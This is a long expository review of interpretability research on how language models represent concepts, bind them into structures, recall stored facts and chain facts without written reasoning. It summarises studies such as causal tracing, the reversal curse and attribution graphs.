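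The strongest challenge to superposition came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to find the polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that made the idea popular, but the essay disputes that superposition explains them. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will put unrelated concepts together because they seldom interfere. Cammarata retrained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes, with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons were now easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated things.

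Cammarata attributes most cases where a language model's neuron appears to mix concepts to "recursive generalization", in which the neuron's role spreads to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main role and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with unrelated positive and negative roles could still count as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one role. A defender of superposition could accept the results for InceptionV1 and still ask for a comparable retraining experiment in a language model, which has to fit in far more concepts.

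The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), contests the practical conclusion that researchers must first untangle the neurons. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. An AI agent wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting how strongly a neuron would activate on each token was harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable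 damage from removing it.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (January 2026), a method that divides a neuron's activations into separate meanings, starts from the opposite premise, that polysemantic neurons are widespread. Both approaches group the occasions when a neuron fires, and part of the disagreement is over whether two groups count as one concept.

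*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by inneratom-ai in November 2026, tested the sparsity result on 23 models. For the same permitted rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A prediction that depends on 286,000 neurons is hard to explain even if each neuron is easy to describe. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The post does not report this test for the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends less on the token's identity.

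Most of this work asks what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what each neuron writes. They interpreted the fixed output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which reads a vector by its average effect on the tokens the model may say now or later, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. (Facts were spread over many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.)

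Shone and Dunlap's result bears on superposition because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector. If a neuron represented two unrelated concepts with activations of the same sign, that vector would have to contain both, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The result suggests that this is rare, at least for concepts that affect the model's words. The lens could miss anything in the vector that has no such effect.

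Their main example also shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret without being abstract. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic until one reads its output. But the two cases are linked by a name, which makes the neuron closer to a word than to a concept. Layer 28 is also close to the output in a 32-layer model, where one would expect word-like neurons.

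Even if every neuron represented only one concept, concepts could still be in superposition in the residual stream. OLMo-3-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so 352,256 output vectors write into a space of 4,096 dimensions. Different concepts could avoid overlapping only if an average of 86 neurons wrote in each direction. Neurons in different layers can write the same concept, so some are likely to share a direction, but an average of 86 would be surprising. The late-2026 results therefore weaken the claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures of concepts more than they weaken the claim that concepts overlap in the residual stream.

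Neurons may already be good enough for practical use. In Part 2 of the same study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors to steer models about as well as trained methods did. But neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

### Binding concepts into structures

Whether concepts are directions or neurons, listing the concepts present is not enough to represent most sentences. For example, adding vectors for "made", "France", "sold" and "Japan" gives the same total for a drink made in France and sold in Japan as for one made in Japan and sold in France, so the total doesn't show which country makes the drink. Cognitive scientists call the problem of representing which concepts go together the binding problem.

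One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, gives every item (a filler) and every position (a role) its own vector and multiplies the two. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent. Their formula for an activation is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and the tensor product ⊗ gives a grid containing every entry of the first vector multiplied by every entry of the second. W and b turn the summed grid into a vector of the right size.

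For a short list, let A be (1, 2), B be (3, 1), the first position (1, 0) and the second position (0, 1).

| Structure | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| A in first position | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B in second position | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Sum for the list A, B | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Sum for the list B, A | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Adding the two letters would give (4, 3) in either order, but the grids for the two orders differ. Multiplying each row by (1, 0) and adding up the results gives the letter in first position. For the list A, B, the results are 1 and 2, which is A. Replacing B with another letter C, say (2, 5), means subtracting the grid for "B in second position" and adding the one for "C in second position". The new rows are (1, 2) and (2, 5), and A is unaffected. These position vectors keep the letters in separate columns, but the same arithmetic works with positions such as (0.6,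 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which spread each letter across both columns.

The method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles, such as each word's distance from both ends of a list. It then adjusts the filler and role vectors, W and b until the formula matches the network's activations as closely as possible. To test the formula, the researchers replace the real activations with its output and check whether the network still gives the right answer. Small networks trained to reverse lists of letters did so at least 99.98% of the time. A version that gave every letter the same role did poorly.

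In seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, the team studied the full stop after a sentence or list, where information about the whole could collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's activation, then gave that network the formula's version of the activation. It correctly reconstructed every sentence of the type "The spy helped the poet". For more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to store something closer to a transcript than to an abstract message. The experiment cannot show that the language models use this information, because a newly trained network extracted it.

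A second experiment tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the prompt, at every layer, and let the model answer. The best roles combined each token's place in the task, such as "adjective of the object", with the place of the token whose activation held the information. When the replacements used these roles, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own.

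The team also edited parts of the structure. Changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that it described the economists, and the model usually rewrote the sentence as if the original had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Editing a word's own position was nearly enough to change the word, but changing its role required edits at other positions too, so the model spreads information about structure more widely than information about which word is present.

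The formula might still have learned a separate vector for every pairing, such as "scientist as subject", with no common part for "scientist". McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some pairings out when they fitted the formula. If the network did not combine fillers and roles systematically, the formula could place the words in the new pairings only by chance, and would be right at most once in n! attempts for n words (once in six for three words). For the full stops in language models, it did substantially better. This is evidence that the models recombine fillers and roles, although they may already have encountered the pairings that were left out of the fitting.

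The researchers chose the roles, so a successful fit shows that those roles are sufficient, but the model may not use exactly those. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) describes an earlier method that learned the roles automatically, but McCoy and colleagues preferred tasks whose structure they already knew. The fillers were individual words or numbers, so the experiments show that a model can bind "spy" to the role of subject, but not whether it would use the same filler for "secret agent" or the French "espion".

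### What it takes to have a concept

If concepts are directions, a model has the concept of France only if its direction for France passes the tests for information and use. The direction's existence is not enough, since any list of 4,096 numbers defines a direction. Having a concept is then a matter of degree, because the direction may be accurate in some contexts and subject to interference in others.

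On the manifold view, some concepts exist only as part of a set. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a point represents Tuesday because it lies between Monday and Wednesday, so a model could hardly have the concept of Tuesday without the other days. A probe for "Tuesday" might work well and still miss the circular structure that lets the model count forward three days.

In the neuron view, a concept corresponds to a part of the network that researchers can switch off. The boundaries between concepts also depend on how the network groups things. A small image model with one neuron for all cars has a concept of a car but perhaps none of a taxi, and a language model may group things in ways that people have no word for. If researchers can't find a human concept in a model, it could be because the model divides the subject differently.

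These three views are partly compatible, since a neuron writes along a direction and a circle lies in the plane of two directions. Filler-and-role structure also requires the model to represent the role a concept plays. A model that activates France whenever champagne comes up may still be unable to distinguish the country that makes a drink from the country that buys it. To use the concept in an answer, it has to represent France as the country whose capital the question asks for.

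## How a stored fact becomes a word

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model must supply a fact that is not in the prompt and express it as a word. Researchers call this factual recall. It is simpler than the two-hop champagne question, where the model has to use one recalled fact to recall another.

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers pieced together an account of how models do this. Suppose the tokenizer keeps each word whole, so the prompt has six tokens. At "Jordan", attention brings in information from "Michael", and the vector comes to represent the athlete instead of the country or the river. Feed-forward layers there add what the model learned about him, such as his sport, league and nationality. Meanwhile, the information that the next word should be a sport moves to the last position, "of". In the upper layers, attention heads carry the sport from "Jordan" to "of",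 and the unembedding turns the result into a high score for "basketball".

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still uses this example and describes two operations at "Jordan". The network first combines the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature for the person, and the weights leading out of that feature then add the associated facts automatically. The paper calls this account idealised. The original evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards, and later work has kept the outline but revised much of the detail.

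### Corrupting and restoring the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which needs three runs of the network. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the noise but restore a single vector, at one layer and one position, to its value from the clean run. The effect of that vector is

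IE = P(answer, with noise and one vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject after layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which was expected so close to the output. The effect at the subject was the new finding, because when the network processes "Needle", it has not yet received the words that ask for a city.

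Restoring the feed-forward layers' output at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team then restored vectors in the lowest layers while keeping the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored vectors lost their effect, so they seem to identify the subject but not yet contain the fact.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the second matrix of a middle feed-forward layer works as a memory:

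W · k ≈ v

Here k (the key) is the list of neuron activations that a subject produces, and v (the value) is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. If the key for the Space Needle were (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum were (0, 1), the first column of W would be the value for the Space Needle and the second would be the value for the Colosseum. Overwriting the first column would then change the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris and leave its answer for the Colosseum as Rome. Real keys overlap, so the team derived a formula for the change to W that inserts the new value while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer even when the prompt was reworded, and mostly kept its answers about other subjects.

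Changing a fact by editing a layer does not prove that the fact was stored there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cites Hase and colleagues, who changed facts by editing layers other than those picked out by methods such as causal tracing. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong new value from one layer can override an old fact from another. Causal tracing gives good evidence about which vectors carry a fact while the model runs, but weaker evidence about which parameters store it.

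### Blocking the route to the last position

If the sport is in the vector at "Jordan", attention has to carry it to "of". Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions. They set those attention weights to zero for several layers in a row and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

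Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "plays the sport", in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. The last position therefore receives the question first and then the information about the subject.

To find out what the subject's vector contained by then, the team applied the unembedding to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The team then measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers had added most of this information. Switching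 off ten early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

The model also uses the vector at "Montana" to predict the next word, which might be partly why tokens such as "quarterback" or "retired" score highly. The word counts alone could not rule this out, but when the researchers replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, attention retrieved the right answer up to 50% less often. This shows that later steps depend on what the layers add to the vectors.

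In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. Blocking attention to the subject throughout reduced this to 30.2%. Attention had to select the answer from many candidates rather than copy the subject's most prominent word, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector. Some of the knowledge may also be in the attention heads. In 30.2% of the successful retrievals in GPT-2 XL, the parameters of at least one head linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer.

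### An answer assembled from partial ones

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, does not simply select "basketball" at the end. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is nearly linear, the researchers could split the score of "basketball" into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. They then split each head's contribution according to the token it came from.

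Some attention heads read from the subject. One of them extracts "basketball" for basketball players but doesn't extract other sports for their players. These heads respond to the subject even when the prompt is about something else, so they still raise the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read from the words "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and the feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of sports in general.

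The following made-up scores show why this works.

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| USA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With only the subject's contributions, a softmax over these four tokens gives "basketball" and "NBA" 41% each. With only the relation's contributions, "basketball" and "tennis" get 44% each. Adding the two sets of contributions gives "basketball" 81%, because it is the only token that scores high on both.

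After "plays the sport of", Pythia raises the score of every sport, no matter who plays, which is close to the text-pattern account of how a model answers the champagne question. It also extracts "basketball" from a vector built up to represent Jordan, which is closer to the other account, and adds the two results. The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, so it is better evidence of how these contributions combine than of how often each is essential.

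### Relations as linear maps

Reading a sport from an athlete's vector could be complicated, or it could be the same simple operation for every athlete. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the simple possibility:

object ≈ W · subject + b

The subject is the vector at the last token of a name in a middle layer, and the object is the vector that the unembedding receives at the end of the prompt. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix W and vector b. To estimate W, the researchers measured how small changes to the subject vector change the object vector, and averaged the result over eight examples. They then multiplied W by a constant because the estimates were too small. If the formula holds, a W estimated from eight musicians should also give the right instrument for other musicians.

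For 48% of the 47 relations, a linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The method worked much less well when applied to the subject's embedding, so the map does not depend on the name alone. Running the formula backwards also gave the change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", which could be used to edit the model's answer.

Where the formula holds, the vectors of many musicians must encode the instrument in a common format. This is a form of recombination, since one readout works for subjects that were not used to estimate it. But the formula often failed for the relation between companies and their chief executives, even though the researchers had kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly. The model had that knowledge in a form that this readout could not extract. Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining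 Data Frequency in Language Models*, later found that linear maps were more common for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text. A common format may therefore develop only with enough examples.

### What later work revised

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important for recall in GPT-style models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models. This is consistent with the claim that the subject's vector gains information, but the claim about which component supplies that information does not hold across models.

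A model can often recall a fact using only some of its layers, rather than by adding a little information to the subject's vector at each one. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of layers that the vector must pass through for the model to recall a given fact. These sets often skipped most of the network and included layers that were not next to each other, but removing any one layer from a set damaged recall. For example, a fact might need layers 3, 4, 9 and 15 (made-up numbers), with each transforming the previous one's output. Averaging over 1,000 facts, as Meng and colleagues did, would make many such paths look like one broad band of middle layers.

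In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined recall in single neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which is evidence against each fact being stored in one place. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which suggests that facts aren't scattered arbitrarily either, and the model reached the answer through several paths of this kind. For Jordan's sport, one would expect neurons that write "NBA", "Chicago" or "athlete" rather than a single neuron for the whole fact.

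This fits the additive account well. Several related concepts each make the answer more likely, so losing one rarely changes it. But "related" is a loose standard, since many concepts have some connection with Michael Jordan. A stricter test would be to predict from the neurons' meanings alone which facts the model would fail to recall if researchers switched those neurons off.

### A description of the entity

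Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the sport of" or "was born in the city of". The layers add his sport, league and nationality to that vector before the network has processed the question, and most of these facts will never appear in the answer. The vector therefore describes Jordan and can't be a plan for the sentence that follows.

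This is the clearest evidence so far that a model forms a representation before it puts a fact into words. Forming it is more like thinking of a person than deciding what to say about them, because the vector at "Jordan" doesn't single out the fact that he plays basketball. The network selects that fact only at the last position, shortly before the word. Recall this simple may not need the activations that a model can report on either, since Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that most basic abilities survive when the main contents of those activations are removed.

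The description depends on what comes before the name. A prompt that begins "In 1994, Michael Jordan played the sport of" should end with "baseball", because he spent that year in the minor leagues. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts with a date in four open-weight models and found that the date affects the answer by two routes. In one, the date changes the vector at the subject's last token, so that it represents the subject as of that year. In the other, information about the date goes directly to the prompt's last position, where feed-forward layers use it to make the answer that fits the date more likely. Both routes contribute on most prompts, and their contributions add up.

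In "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", the request comes before the name, so it could influence which facts the layers add to the name's vector. Geva and colleagues found that information from the relation reached the last position before information from the subject in both word orders, but the subject's vector could still have differed between them. So the strict claim that the network retrieves attributes before it has the question applies only when the name comes first.

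### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

The order in which a sentence gives a fact strongly affects whether a model can recall it, which should not happen if the model stores facts in a form independent of wording. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then complete the statement from the name, but when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", they were no more likely to give Barrington's name than a random one. The effect also appeared with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

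Chughtai and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the recall path. Training on the sentence about Barrington trains the layers at "Barrington" to add the film, and attention heads to extract it. It does not train the layers at "Time" to add Barrington, because her name does not come after the title. Recalling the film from her name and recalling her name from the film are separate lookups, and training improves only the one it uses. Models also typically use different matrices to read and write a name, so recognising "Daphne Barrington" in a prompt and producing it token by token are different skills. The explanation is plausible, but they describe their evidence for it as indirect.

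The way a model is trained strongly affects how well it recalls facts in reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the text around them. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For example, "Daphne Barrington directed the film" would also appear as "film the directed Daphne Barrington". The models became much better at reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

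Models fail partly because they can't retrieve a connection they have stored. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, which contain both the name and the description. Models trained on sentences that began with the name could now match a description to its name, but those trained on sentences that began with the description could not. The first group had stored a connection between Barrington and the film, and could use it once her name was in the prompt. The paper concludes that models tend to start recall from names, which is consistent with the path through "Jordan".

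Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), found that models generally handled reversals better when the original statements were in the prompt than when they had learned them through fine-tuning. Models can therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but fine-tuning on one direction does not reliably store the other, although it sometimes did when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Wang and Sun, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), attribute the failure to models representing a concept differently depending on whether it is the subject or the object of a fact. A network they built to predict representations instead of tokens learned to reverse facts without reversed training text.

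This evidence suggests that a model stores the fact as something like a property attached to Barrington. That is less abstract than the proposition that she directed the film, which is the same whether one starts from her or from the film. The property can still be independent of the exact words, since a model may give it in answer to many differently worded questions about her.

### Stored but out of reach

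A model can fail to recall a fact when the wording changes, even if the direction stays the same. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on a new statement, the model answered correctly 99.6% of the time for that statement and 82.1% of the time for a paraphrase. When they also limited how far the parameters could change, these rates fell to 92.3% and 47.2%.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, the models could recite it almost perfectly but failed nearly all of the questions about the second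 half. When the training text included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of these questions correctly.

Probes showed where the difference arose. In models trained on varied biographies, a linear probe could read a person's employer from the activations at the person's name, which matches the recall path for "Jordan". In models trained on one version of each biography, the probe could read the employer only after much of the rest of the biography, just before the model was due to write it. These models had memorised a text, with each fact attached to the words that lead up to it. The same kind of network can therefore learn to attach knowledge to an entity or to a string, depending on the training text. Famous people and places appear in many differently worded documents, which may be why experiments on Michael Jordan and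 the Space Needle find such a clear path.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) extends the point about frequency to current models, using questions about scholarly references. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of model size and the amount of training data on the topic. This relationship explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. At the bottom of the curve, models invented references in the standard format. The additive account would predict this if the relation contributed its usual share (here, the form of a reference) and the subject contributed almost nothing.

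A fact can remain in a model's parameters even when the model no longer puts it into words. In their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those that generalised best seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs switch on a different behaviour. We can't learn much from these findings about how abstract the hidden knowledge is.

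### Facts that do not cross languages

A model can represent "book" in much the same way in German and Chinese and still recall a fact in German that it fails to recall in Chinese. Goldman and colleagues (2025) tested for such failures with *ECLeKTic*, a set of questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. They translated each question into the other languages. The leading models of the time often answered correctly in the language of the article but not in the others.

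A model that shares concepts across languages may still recall a fact in one language but not another, because recall takes two steps. The name has to lead to the right description, and the relevant part of that description has to become a word in the right language. If a person is obscure, the model may have seen their name only in German texts. If the Chinese spelling doesn't produce the same vector, the layers that would add the facts don't get the input they need. The fact is then tied to one form of the name, which counts against a fully abstract store of knowledge.

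Other failures occur later. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro and colleagues, 2024) found that the stage that adds facts to the subject was largely independent of language, while the stage that extracts the answer depended on it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examined facts that models got right in some languages and wrong in others. In many cases, the model had reached the right answer in a language-independent form in its middle layers, and the error arose in the final layers, where the model converts that answer into a word in the target language.

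## Unstated intermediate facts and planned words

A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" recalls a fact and writes it immediately. Sometimes a model needs something it will not write next. To answer the champagne question, it may need France, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To write a rhyming line, it may need a word that comes only at the end of the line. These cases are a good test of whether models form ideas before words, because a state that represents France or the coming rhyme is neither a record of the input nor the last step before the next token.

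### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of both unstated intermediate facts and planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the next token.

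To get the features, they trained a transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward part from that part's input instead of reproducing the activations it receives. Their version had 30 million features, and a feature could also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

A transcoder's predictions are never exact. For each prompt, the researchers add the missing difference back in as an error term, and they fix the attention weights at the values that the model computed. With these corrections, the transcoder version gives the same output as the model on that prompt. If the scaling factors in the normalisation steps are fixed too, the path from one feature to another becomes linear, and its contribution is a product:

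contribution of s to t = zₛ · wₛₜ

where zₛ is the strength of feature s, and wₛₜ is how much each unit of s adds to the input of feature t on this prompt. If a Texas feature had a strength of 4 and each unit added 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", the contribution would be 2 (the numbers are made up). The researchers remove the small contributions and group features with similar roles by hand.

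The graph describes the transcoder version, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the team changes the features in the original model and checks whether the effects match. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can't explain why a head reads from one position instead of another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, says that interpreting one graph took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words.

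### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word or idea "capital" activate others that promote names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote "Austin". Some capital features are fairly abstract, since one also responds to a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province.

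According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model uses both a two-step route, from "Dallas" to Texas to "Austin", and a shortcut that links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". The text-pattern account includes only the shortcut, which needs no internal state for Texas.

Suppressing features can show whether the two-step route affects the model's answer. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals in general but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the features that promote capitals in general, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

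The most direct test replaced the intermediate fact. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct link would still have favoured "Austin", because "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The result also meets the condition that a representation can be wrong, since the altered state misrepresented where Dallas is and the answer followed the state. (Researchers have since swapped intermediate facts using the Jacobian lens as well.)

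The swap shows that later layers can use a state's identity to find its capital, whichever city that identity came from. It gives weaker evidence about how much the original answer depended on Texas rather than on the shortcut. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. This goes further than removing them and may itself lower the score of "Austin". Some replacements also needed stronger activation than others, mainly when the new place was not a US state.

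### Combining facts without writing out the steps

Researchers call these two-hop questions, because the answer takes two lookups. It has been difficult to show that models can answer them in general without writing anything in between. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate fact is 1984, but a model might answer "United States" without using it, because that country often appears in texts about her or is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

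Such filtering is never complete, because nobody can search the whole training text for every hint of an answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional statements that linked A to B and B to C. Since no text linked A to C, a model could connect them only through B. The models succeeded when they wrote out the intermediate step, but failed when they had to answer immediately.

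A later version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), narrows the claim. Models still failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training, so they can use an intermediate fact in some cases. The paper also attributes most of the earlier success on natural two-hop questions to memorised answers.

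The order of the layers may explain part of this. A network has to find B before it can look up C, and each layer runs only once per position. If the layers that store the link from B to C come before the layer where B appears, the network can no longer use that link at that position. Writing B down solves this because B then enters the network again at the first layer. Facts that appear often in training may be available at more layers than facts learned from a few fine-tuning examples. That would make the Dallas question an easy case, since Texas and its capital appear in many texts.

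Newer models do much better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which tests these models on largely unrelated real-world facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time.

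GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. The table shows the results for two models from 2025, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question).

| Model | Filler | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | no | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 60% | 34% |

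No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The results for Gemini are slightly less certain, because its developer does not let users switch off written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain nothing about Tesla or radon, but the network runs all its layers at each number's position and can use that computation for other work. Because the numbers are the same for every question, they can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the way a written intermediate answer can. They give the network more parallel computation without a longer chain of steps.

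Retrieving facts seems to be harder for these models than chaining them. When Greenblatt's prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop ones. However, a model with tables only needs to match strings, and that may be easier than chaining facts from its parameters. Opus 4's two-hop score also rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts.

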